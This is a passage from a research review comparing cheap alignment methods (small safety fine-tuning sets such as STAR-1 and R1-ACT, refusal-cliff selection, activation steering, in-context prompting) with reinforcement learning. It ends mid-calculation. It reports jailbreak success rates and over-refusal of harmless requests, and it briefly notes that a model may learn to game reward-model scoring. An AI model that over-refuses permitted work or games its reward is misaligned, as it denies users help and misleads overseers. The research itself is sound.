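In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote most of the rest by hand.

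People compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65% of cases and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, but it started from a different pretrained model, so the result doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B.

LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that showed malicious intent. A small dataset seems to teach mostly what its examples cover. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Llama 3 8B did far better at school maths after training on 1,000 maths examples than after training on LIMA's 1,000. The natural next step was to train a model on 1,000 examples that were all about safety.

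### STAR-1 and R1-ACT

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request along with a written policy for that type of harm, so that its chain of thought would apply the policy. They then used GPT-4o to score the answers for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and from these they selected 1,000, keeping a balance of sources and types of harm.

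They fine-tuned five R1-Distill models and averaged the results over four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

| R1-Distill model | Safe answers, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs, or six GPU-hours, not counting the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. Selecting examples by score helped, since the 7B model gave safe answers 93.3% of the time when trained on the selected examples and 83.9% when trained on 1,000 lower-scoring ones.

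Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with the starting models, the SafeChain dataset, and instruction-tuned models from the same families. Training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples brought the 7B model to only 70.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.7%. The instruction-tuned models are the closest of these to an expensive baseline, because their developers gave them extensive safety training. But they aren't reasoning models, and their training served many purposes besides safety.

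In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, concentrated on the form of the reasoning instead. They found that R1-Distill models can usually tell whether a request is harmful when asked, but often help with it anyway. Simply telling the 7B model to make that judgement before responding lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%. To make the habit more reliable, they sampled 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests from existing data and gave each a short chain of thought with three steps:

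1. Restate the request.
2. Judge whether it is harmful.
3. Stop there if it is, or work out an answer if it isn't.

Training an 8B model this way took 90 minutes on a single GPU. It cut the model's compliance with harmful requests from 79.4% to 9.8%, while training on STAR-1 cut it to 17.5%. The model's reasoning average rose from 58.1 to 59.8. The 7B model did less well. After training, it complied with 17.1% of harmful requests, and its reasoning average fell from 72.6 to 69.5. Again, the comparisons were with the starting model and other fine-tuning datasets.

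The 100 harmless examples had a surprisingly large effect. Without them, the 7B model complied with only 4.1% of harmful requests, but it answered just 22.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 69.6% with them. With a dataset this small, a slight change in the mixture can decide which method looks safest, especially if a study reports only compliance with harmful requests.

### The refusal cliff

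Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, chose examples using the model's activations. They trained a small classifier to predict from the activations at a given token whether the model would refuse, and applied it along the whole chain of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. This suggests that these models recognise harmful requests but something suppresses the refusal. Consistent with this, switching off a small fraction of the attention heads restored many refusals.

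If the cliff is the problem, the most useful training examples should be those where it is steepest. Let I be the refusal score while it is high and I′ the score at the end. The misalignment score is

$$\text{MS} = I - I'.$$

A request scores 0.7 if I = 0.9 and I′ = 0.2, and near zero if the model is already on course to refuse it. Yin and colleagues trained 8B and 7B R1-Distill models on the 700 highest-scoring of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. Each cell gives the 8B result, then the 7B one.

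| Training examples | Successful attacks, JailbreakBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7, 45.4 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7, 42.9 |
| 5,616 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8, 43.7 |
| 700 with the steepest cliffs | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7, 44.7 |

Yin and colleagues describe the 700-example models as comparable in safety to the models trained on the full dataset. Averaged over the four attack results, the 700 examples achieved 88% of the full dataset's improvement with under 2% of the data. But attacks still succeeded about three times as often on the 700-example models, at 5.0% compared with 1.6%.

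The results also lack a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples. LIMA and STAR-1 both suggest that a small sample can work well, so some of the benefit attributed to the cliff may come from using any 700 reasonable examples. The baseline here is more SFT, so the 88% doesn't measure performance against reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) took its prompts from STAR-1 and replaced DeepSeek-R1's answers with a reward. It used REINFORCE++, which has no critic but keeps PPO-style clipping and a KL penalty. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B model trained on preferences, scored the chain of thought and the answer together. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore both used a small set of prompts, and the main difference was whether the model imitated DeepSeek-R1's answers or received scores for its own.

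Two tests measured safety. AttaQ contains adversarial questions, and a separate reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
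| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

With R1-Distill, SFT recovered 95% of reinforcement learning's gain on AttaQ and about 83% on AIR-Bench. With Qwen3-8B, it recovered only about 63% and 61%.

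Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT damages reasoning, but most of their evidence for this comes from other datasets. STAR-1 left R1-Distill's average over the four reasoning tests at 54.5, exactly where it started, and raised Qwen3's from 67.7 to 68.1. Reinforcement learning did slightly better, with 55.9 and 68.5. For these models, then, the choice between the two methods is mainly about safety. (This doesn't hold for every model. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, it lost 17 points.)

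The third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, has a quite different architecture. STAR-1 raised its AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for R1-Distill. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the data, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's answers and R1-Distill models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Consistent with this, Granite assigned lower probabilities to the least likely tokens in STAR-1 than R1-Distill did.

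But Granite also started out safer than R1-Distill, as did Qwen3-8B, which gained only 0.05 from STAR-1. Reinforcement learning's gains shrank too, from 0.41 on R1-Distill to 0.08 on Qwen3 and a little over 0.05 on Granite. The starting models therefore probably explain much of the difference between STAR-1's gains of 0.39 on R1-Distill and 0.02 on Granite. Granite still had room to improve, though, because it scored below R1-Distill after both had trained on STAR-1. SFT recovered roughly 40% or less of reinforcement learning's gain on Granite, which supports the explanation about mismatched data. Jia and colleagues report only AttaQ scores for Granite, so we don't know whether either method affected its reasoning.

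They also found that Qwen3-8B is less safe when it writes out a chain of thought, as Yan and colleagues had found with Qwen3-32B. On AttaQ's deception questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 without a chain of thought and 0.71 with one. The gap was even larger between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 0.35 on the same questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning and scored 0.91.

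### Four safety rewards instead of one

Sun and colleagues built a more elaborate form of reinforcement learning for safety. SAVeR² has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model does one pass of SFT on 100 prompts from STAR-1, with answers that assess the request, explain the danger, refuse and suggest something safe instead.
2. **Selection.** The warmed-up model answers a large pool of safety and reasoning prompts several times. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest and mostly keep those of medium difficulty, which leaves 1,000 training examples for the 1.5B model, 2,000 for 7B and 3,000 for 14B.
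3. **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO trains the model on safety and reasoning together.

GPT-4o gives four safety rewards, which measure whether the chain of thought identifies the risk, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the chain of thought and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful help within safe limits. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but unlike the program checks in RLVR, the rewards depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Its scores agreed with human annotators' 90% to 94% of the time.

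To protect reasoning, SAVeR² changes the safety gradient g_s whenever its inner product with the reasoning gradient g_r is negative. It adds c copies of g_r to g_s, where

$$c = -\frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{g_r \cdot g_r},$$

which is just enough to bring the inner product up to zero. Suppose g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so c is 1 and the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). It removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse and keeps the rest. This guarantees no harm only for very small steps and only on the reasoning objective used in training, so a model can still lose ability on other tests.

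Sun and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO and GRPO, with a single reward for safe responses. The table shows their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Three of the eight safety scores come from the Beyond Safe Answers (BSA) test. One measures whether the final answer is safe, another whether the chain of thought recognises the danger, and the third combines the two. The middle column leaves out the two scores that depend on the chain of thought.

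| Training | All eight safety scores | Without the two chain-of-thought scores | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 49.3 | 65.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 82.8 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 94.5 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 94.2 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 97.8 | 64.8 |

STAR-1 did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. At 14B, it beat both PPO (75.9) and GRPO (82.1), with 87.2 on all eight scores. At 7B, it recovered 79% of SAVeR²'s safety gain on all eight scores and 92% without the two chain-of-thought scores. A developer could therefore conclude that 1,000 examples match reinforcement learning or fall well short of it, depending on the reinforcement learning baseline.

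SAVeR² also had a smaller alignment tax than STAR-1 at 7B, 0.7 points compared with 4.0. Most of its loss was on LiveCodeBench, where the model solved 66 problems before training, 56 after SAVeR² and 60 after STAR-1. Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full 671B DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 chips. The share of chains of thought that correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. They didn't train the 671B model on STAR-1, so we don't know whether the small dataset would match SAVeR² at that size.

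### How much of the lead comes from reinforcement learning?

SAVeR²'s biggest lead is on BSA, where its combined score was 78.0 and STAR-1's was 53.8. The test closely resembles one of the training rewards, since both check whether the chain of thought identifies the risk. When Sun and colleagues removed that reward, the BSA score fell to 52.1, slightly below STAR-1's. Rewarding good safety reasoning does improve it, which may be the main appeal for people who monitor chains of thought. But the BSA result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes models safer in ways the reward doesn't measure.

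The same worry applies less to Jia and colleagues. They use a reward model for both training and AttaQ scoring, so the trained model might have learned to give answers that reward models in general score highly. But its lead over SFT on R1-Distill was larger on AIR-Bench, which doesn't use a reward model, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A more serious problem is that they report no test on harmless requests, even though AIR-Bench gives credit for every refusal.

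Sun and colleagues also tested how often the models refused harmless requests. The safety scores in their main comparison match those of a version of SAVeR² trained without harmless prompts, which refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, compared with 35.0% for STAR-1. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered SAVeR²'s refusal rate to 22.3%, but also reduced its lead over STAR-1 on two safety tests from 4.7 points to 1.8.

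STAR-1 can benefit from harmless examples too. When Wang and colleagues added up to 915 of them, the share of borderline harmless requests that two models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. SAVeR² seems to have reduced refusals more, with a smaller loss of safety, which is one of the better arguments for reinforcement learning, though the tests differ.

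Differences in training data explain some of the remaining difference. SAVeR² trained on reasoning problems as well as safety prompts, while STAR-1 contains no reasoning problems. Without them, SAVeR² scored 90.6 on MATH-500 and 30.1 on LiveCodeBench, no better overall than STAR-1's 90.4 and 36.1. So SAVeR²'s small alignment tax seems to depend on the reasoning data, which a developer could also add to SFT. In another test, SAVeR² resisted 97.3% of jailbreak attacks across three kinds, while STAR-1 resisted 86.7%. This may be partly because SAVeR²'s safety prompts included jailbreaks.

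Neither paper gives strong evidence that it tuned the cheap method as carefully as its own. Jia and colleagues say they followed STAR-1's recommended settings, but they used half the default learning rate and twice the default batch size given by Wang and colleagues. With the larger batch size, five passes through 1,000 examples amount to about 20 updates instead of 40. These changes could easily leave a model less safe, and they might also help explain why STAR-1 did so little damage to reasoning in their experiments.

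In Sun and colleagues' tests, R1-ACT left the 1.5B model slightly *less* safe than before, with 29.7% safe answers on StrongREJECT compared with 32.9% for the starting model. In and colleagues had found that the same model complied with only 6.4% of StrongREJECT requests after R1-ACT. Different judges can't plausibly account for a gap that large, so one of the two setups probably went wrong. (Some of Sun and colleagues' other figures are puzzling too. By their stated settings, the warm-up consists of a single small update, yet it raised the 1.5B model's safety average from 31.0 to 72.5.)

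Compute may also matter, since neither paper gives the two methods equal GPU-hours. *ThinkSafe* does compare running times. On Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuning on the model's own filtered safety answers gave better safety than GRPO and similar reasoning performance. It took about a seventh of the time, including the time to generate the data. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model, but the result suggests that SFT's weakness on Qwen3 and Granite may come more from training on answers the model didn't write than from imitation itself.

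The direct comparisons only cover models up to 14B, and it's hard to predict their results on a frontier model. Larger R1-Distill models started out safer and gained less from STAR-1 (27.7 points at 32B, compared with 54.5 at 1.5B). If the remaining failures are mostly difficult jailbreaks, a fixed set of 1,000 answers may not cover them, and reinforcement learning's lead could grow. But *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes unsafe responses to difficult prompts as a persistent problem for both kinds of training. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that both can also teach a model to rely on superficial cues in wording and format, so that its safety collapses when the prompt template changes.

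The evidence supports using a small dataset instead of ordinary safety reinforcement learning on R1-Distill models of up to 14B parameters, provided the developer also checks how the model responds to harmless requests. For other model families, the developer should first try training on answers written by the model itself, and should run reinforcement learning on the same prompts before claiming that the two methods match.

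## What should prompting and activation steering be compared with?

Researchers usually compare activation steering with prompting, and prompting usually works better for making a model bring up a given topic. Some newer steering methods match prompting on that task, and steering can do better than a simple prompt at changing a model's personality or emotional tone. But very few of these studies include a model trained with RLHF or reasoning RL, so they can show that steering controls a narrow trait well but can't show that it could replace alignment training.

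### How AxBench scores steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that much of the later work uses. It covers 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The simplest steering method it includes is the difference in means, the usual way of finding a steering vector. GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions and works the concept into each answer, and Gemma answers 72 instructions normally. The steering vector v is Gemma's average activation at one layer on the first set of answers minus its average on the second, scaled to length 1.

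While Gemma generates text, Wu and colleagues add αv to its activations at that layer. If the strength α is too low, the concept doesn't appear, but raising it makes Gemma worse at answering the question. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it responds to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

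$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores nothing.

For the prompting baseline, the researchers had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's text. They also fine-tuned Gemma on the 72 examples that contain the concept. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by training a small change to its activations instead of its weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a single steering direction from the examples. The table averages the scores for two layers of each model.

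| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SFT, all parameters | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the smaller model, prompting ties with the best fine-tuning method. It leads only on the 9B model, which follows prompts much better, while the other methods score about the same at both sizes. If that trend continues, prompting is even harder to beat on today's much larger models.

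SFT on 72 examples uses the most compute of any method in the table, and Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it for only 20 of the concepts. It still uses little compute by the standards of alignment training, so AxBench ranks low-compute methods against each other.

### Steering catches up on AxBench

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of a concept and the activations of the model being steered. After training on about 16,000 descriptions, the network scored 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B for concepts in its training data, slightly above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. On new concepts it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Prompting needs no training for a new concept, so HyperSteer matched it only by using more compute.

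Sparse autoencoders did badly in the original test, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this was partly because their features were poorly labeled. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has a direction that researchers can steer with, but they have to work out what the feature represents. In AxBench, language models labeled the features automatically. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. With the best matches, steering on several forums came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, but it stayed behind prompting.

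The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the autoencoder was scored on tags that happened to match a feature well. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. I don't think that is a reason to leave it out, since anyone who can steer an instruction-tuned model can also prompt it. The objection does matter for claims about how much training each method needs. A one-line prompt works well because of the model's earlier training, and steering Gemma depends on the same training, since two of the three AxBench scores are for fluency and for answering the question.

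Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to copy what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its activations h:

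$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z.$$

Here z is the steering vector. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. When applied at every layer, the method scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, higher than prompting on both models.

The steering method did less well on instructions about format. Its best version followed 71.9% of them on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. This is partly because five of the 12 instruction types need a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" can't supply. With those types removed, one version beat prompting on three of four models.

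Combining prompting and steering worked better than either alone. Adding token-specific steering to the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 85.7% to 93.1% and Phi-3-mini's from 72.5% to 89.8%, but made answers slightly less coherent. This supports using steering to supplement prompting rather than replace it.

### Truthfulness, personality and emotion

AxBench mostly tests whether a model can work a topic into its answers, which prompts are naturally good at. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) also tests three other kinds of behaviour. Its method starts with the difference between the average activations for the target concept and the average across all concepts. It then keeps only the part of that difference in directions where activations vary more for the target than for the other concepts. This is meant to remove accidental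 features of the examples, such as their topic or length. In one check, where about 90% of the examples came from a single topic, the unfiltered vector's score fell by 46% and the filtered vector's fell by 12%.

The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
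| None | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting also won on AxBench for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but contrastive covariance steering beat it on the other three tests, though by only half a point on Qwen3's personality test. The unsteered score of 0.17 suggests that the sparse autoencoders in the original AxBench results, which scored about the same, may have achieved almost nothing. However, the 0.17 comes from a different judge and fewer concepts than those results.

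The prompts in this comparison were probably not very good. Xenos and colleagues tuned each steering method for each concept, while the prompting baseline was a short instruction to focus on the concept. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Gemma scored 7.6 points lower with the prompt than without it. That looks more like a bad prompt than a limit of prompting. Researchers who try 14 steering strengths should also try 14 prompt wordings, and choose between them on the same held-out examples.

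Contrastive covariance steering also weakened less than a system prompt in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with this steering method and from 91% to 71% with the prompt. Ordinary difference-in-means steering did much worse than either, falling from 36% to 10%. The test covered only five concepts, and repeating the instruction every few turns might have helped the prompt, but its fading effect is a weakness if a trait has to last.

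### Steering or fine-tuning with ten examples

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole et al., 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on very little data. Its steering method adjusts the steering strength to the context. It learns how to do this from ten example answers per task, and also needs up to 200 labelled prompts to find the steering vector. The fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT (the family that includes LoReFT), were trained on the same ten answers. The tasks included translating, summarising and refusing unsafe requests.

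The main comparison covers ten tasks and leaves out prompting, but the paper also gives results for a prompt that only states the task. The last row is the average of those results over the same ten tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| LoRA | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ReFT | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Steering with a fixed strength | 64.0 | 52.5 |
| Prompt that states the task | 86.8 | 55.9 |

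For Qwen2.5-7B, a plain prompt, which needs no training, did as well as the new method. Fine-tuning was best for the 1B model, which is presumably too small to follow prompts reliably.

Average scores obscure the results for refusing toxic requests, the task that matters most for safety. Qwen2.5-7B refused 68% of the time with prompting, 97% with contextual steering and 100% with LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 44%, 95% and 100%. With only 50 test prompts, the gap between steering and LoRA could be chance, but both clearly beat prompting. So prompting isn't always the strongest low-compute baseline, and a study of refusals should also include fine-tuning on a few examples.

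Steering towards refusal also lowered scores on ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points with steering and 6 with LoRA, while Llama-3.1-70B lost 18 with steering and 46 with LoRA.

### Preference training and reasoning RL as baselines

*YaPO* (2026) describes two methods for training steering vectors on preferences: BiPO, which uses a loss similar to DPO's, and RePS, which needs no reference model. The natural baseline for these vectors is full training on the same preference data, preferably online.

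Heyman and Vandeputte come closest to this. Their AxBench comparison includes published scores for LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS. On Gemma-2-9B, these were 0.631 and 0.757, far below prompting's 1.075. But the scores come from small offline runs on synthetic data about single concepts, so they are weak evidence of how steering compares with RLHF.

At least one study has used reasoning RL as the baseline for activation steering. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one steering vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers. They compared this with training all the parameters by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 66.0% to 87.2%. On MATH, the vectors achieved between 80% and 116% of the gain from full training,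 depending on the model.

Some of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format. The pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.6% on GSM8K, while Li measured 31.2% for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The reward required the answer to be in a box, and learning to put it there would account for many of the points gained. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more convincing because that model started from a reasonable score.

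These vectors have very few parameters, which saves memory and storage, but the model still has to generate many answers to each problem during training. *Label-free steering* (2026) removes the need for known correct answers. It trains about 100,000 steering parameters using the model's own majority vote as the reward.

How much steering recovers of the gap between a pretrained model and a reasoning model depends heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine such pairs with a hybrid method that needs a reasoning model running alongside to decide when to steer. Steering the pretrained model recovered about 76% of the gap on average when the reasoning model was trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was distilled by SFT on another model's solutions. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills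 it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The claim that steering recovers most of what reasoning training adds may therefore be true when the baseline is Open-Reasoner-Zero and false when it is R1-Distill.

All of these experiments are about maths, so they don't show that vectors could make a model honest or safe.

### Aligning a pretrained model with a prompt

In-context alignment is the one line of work where prompting competes with full alignment training. It starts from a pretrained model that can barely hold a conversation and puts everything the model needs to behave like an assistant into the prompt. The best-known version, URIAL (2023), uses a system prompt and three fixed examples of questions with good answers, formatted in Markdown.

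*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the prompt matter, using the pretrained Llama 2 models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and three other qualities.

| Contents of the prompt, Llama 2 70B | Average rating | Tokens, including the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.12 | 11 |
| + Markdown layout | 2.98 | 18 |
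| + layout and system prompt | 3.81 | 121 |
| + layout, system prompt and three examples | 4.83 | 916 |

Most of the improvement comes from the examples. Even the 7B model, given only the examples, scored 4.28, higher than the 70B model without them.

The expensive baseline here was Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. With every version of the full prompt, the prompted model beat it at 70B but lost to it at 7B and 13B. The prompted models kept more of their factual knowledge. On a set of factual questions, the 70B model scored 34.3 with the standard URIAL prompt, compared with 29.4 for the chat model. The prompted models were worse at conversations with several turns and at following precise instructions.

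This is the right kind of comparison for a claim that a method can replace alignment training, because both models start from the same pretrained model. But Llama-2-chat dates from 2023, and current chat models have had much more preference training and usually reasoning RL as well. Three short examples can show a model what a polite, careful answer looks like, but I doubt they could teach it to work through a hard problem for thousands of tokens. A new test could compare the pretrained Olmo 3 model, when prompted, with the finished Instruct and Think versions.

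### The cost of a long prompt

URIAL adds about 900 tokens to every request, so whether it is cheaper than training depends on how many requests the model handles.

As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token and 6N to train on one. If fine-tuning uses T training tokens and the prompt adds L tokens to each request, the total costs are equal after n requests, where

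$$2N L n = 6 N T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{3T}{L}.$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each for five passes, or 2.5 million training tokens in total. A 900-token prompt would use up the saving from not fine-tuning after about 8,300 requests, and a 50-token instruction would do so after 150,000.

The actual break-even point is usually later than the calculated one, because the calculation leaves out failed training runs and the labour of preparing data. Developers can also store the model's internal results for a fixed prompt and reuse them, which removes most of the repeated work, although the stored results take up memory and the prompt still uses part of the context window. Even a long prompt stays cheaper than full RLHF or reasoning RL for a very long time. Steering with a fixed vector adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, which is an advantage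 over prompting when the two work equally well.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

The table lists the most expensive comparison in each study.

| Study | Most expensive comparison | Preference training or RL? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SFT on 72 examples per concept | No |
| Sun, Baskaran and colleagues | AxBench's SFT and LoRA scores | No |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | AxBench's LoRA score | No |
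| Heyman and Vandeputte | SFT, and LoRA trained with RePS | Offline preferences |
| Xenos and colleagues | Prompting and other steering | No |
| Hsu and colleagues | LoRA and ReFT on ten examples | No |
| Sinii and colleagues | RLVR on all parameters | Yes, for maths |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Llama-2-chat | Yes, RLHF |

For a narrow trait, such as a cheerful tone or a habit of mentioning sources, studies can leave out RL baselines. Nobody would run RLHF to make a chatbot cheerful if a sentence in the system prompt were enough. Steering should be compared with prompting first, because prompting takes minutes, needs no access to the model's internals, and still often works better. If steering can't beat a well-tuned prompt on quality, it needs some other advantage that the study tests for, such as lasting longer in a conversation or resisting users who tell the model to ignore its instructions.

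To show that steering or prompting could replace alignment training, an experiment has to start with a model that hasn't had that training and compare the result with a model that has. Nearly all the steering experiments above can't support this claim because they steer models that are already instruction-tuned. Aligning a model also means changing many behaviours together. A vector that makes a model more truthful may leave its refusals unchanged or make them worse, so the experiment has to test helpfulness, refusals and unnecessary refusals with all the vectors applied at once.

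Steering a reasoning model can also affect its chain of thought. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that adding or subtracting vectors in R1-Distill models changed how often they backtracked and expressed uncertainty. The change was intended there, but a vector meant to adjust tone could have a similar effect by accident. A model that checks its work less often may give worse answers while still sounding pleasant.

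The usual steering tests are too short to detect this. AxBench stops each answer at 128 tokens, and Xenos and colleagues allowed 300 with Qwen3's chain of thought switched off. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard maths problem. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token, so small errors can build up over an answer that long. A prompt's effect could also fade, as it did over 20 turns of conversation. Researchers should run the prompted, steered and unmodified reasoning models on long problems and multi-step tasks, with the same token limit and the chain of thought switched on. They should also try steering only the final answer, which would show whether any loss of accuracy comes from interfering with the reasoning.

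## When is a cheap method aligned enough?

"Aligned enough" can be a relative standard, meaning that the cheap method must not be worse than an expensive baseline by more than a stated margin. It can also be a fixed standard for a particular use, such as at most one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks, regardless of how other models perform.

A researcher who claims that a cheap method can replace an expensive one needs the relative standard. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs the fixed one, because an expensive baseline can be unsafe for some uses and much safer than necessary for others.

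### No worse by more than a margin

Suppose a cheaply aligned model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 test prompts (3%), and the expensive baseline gives them to 20 of another 1,000 (2%). The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{1000}+\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0070,$$

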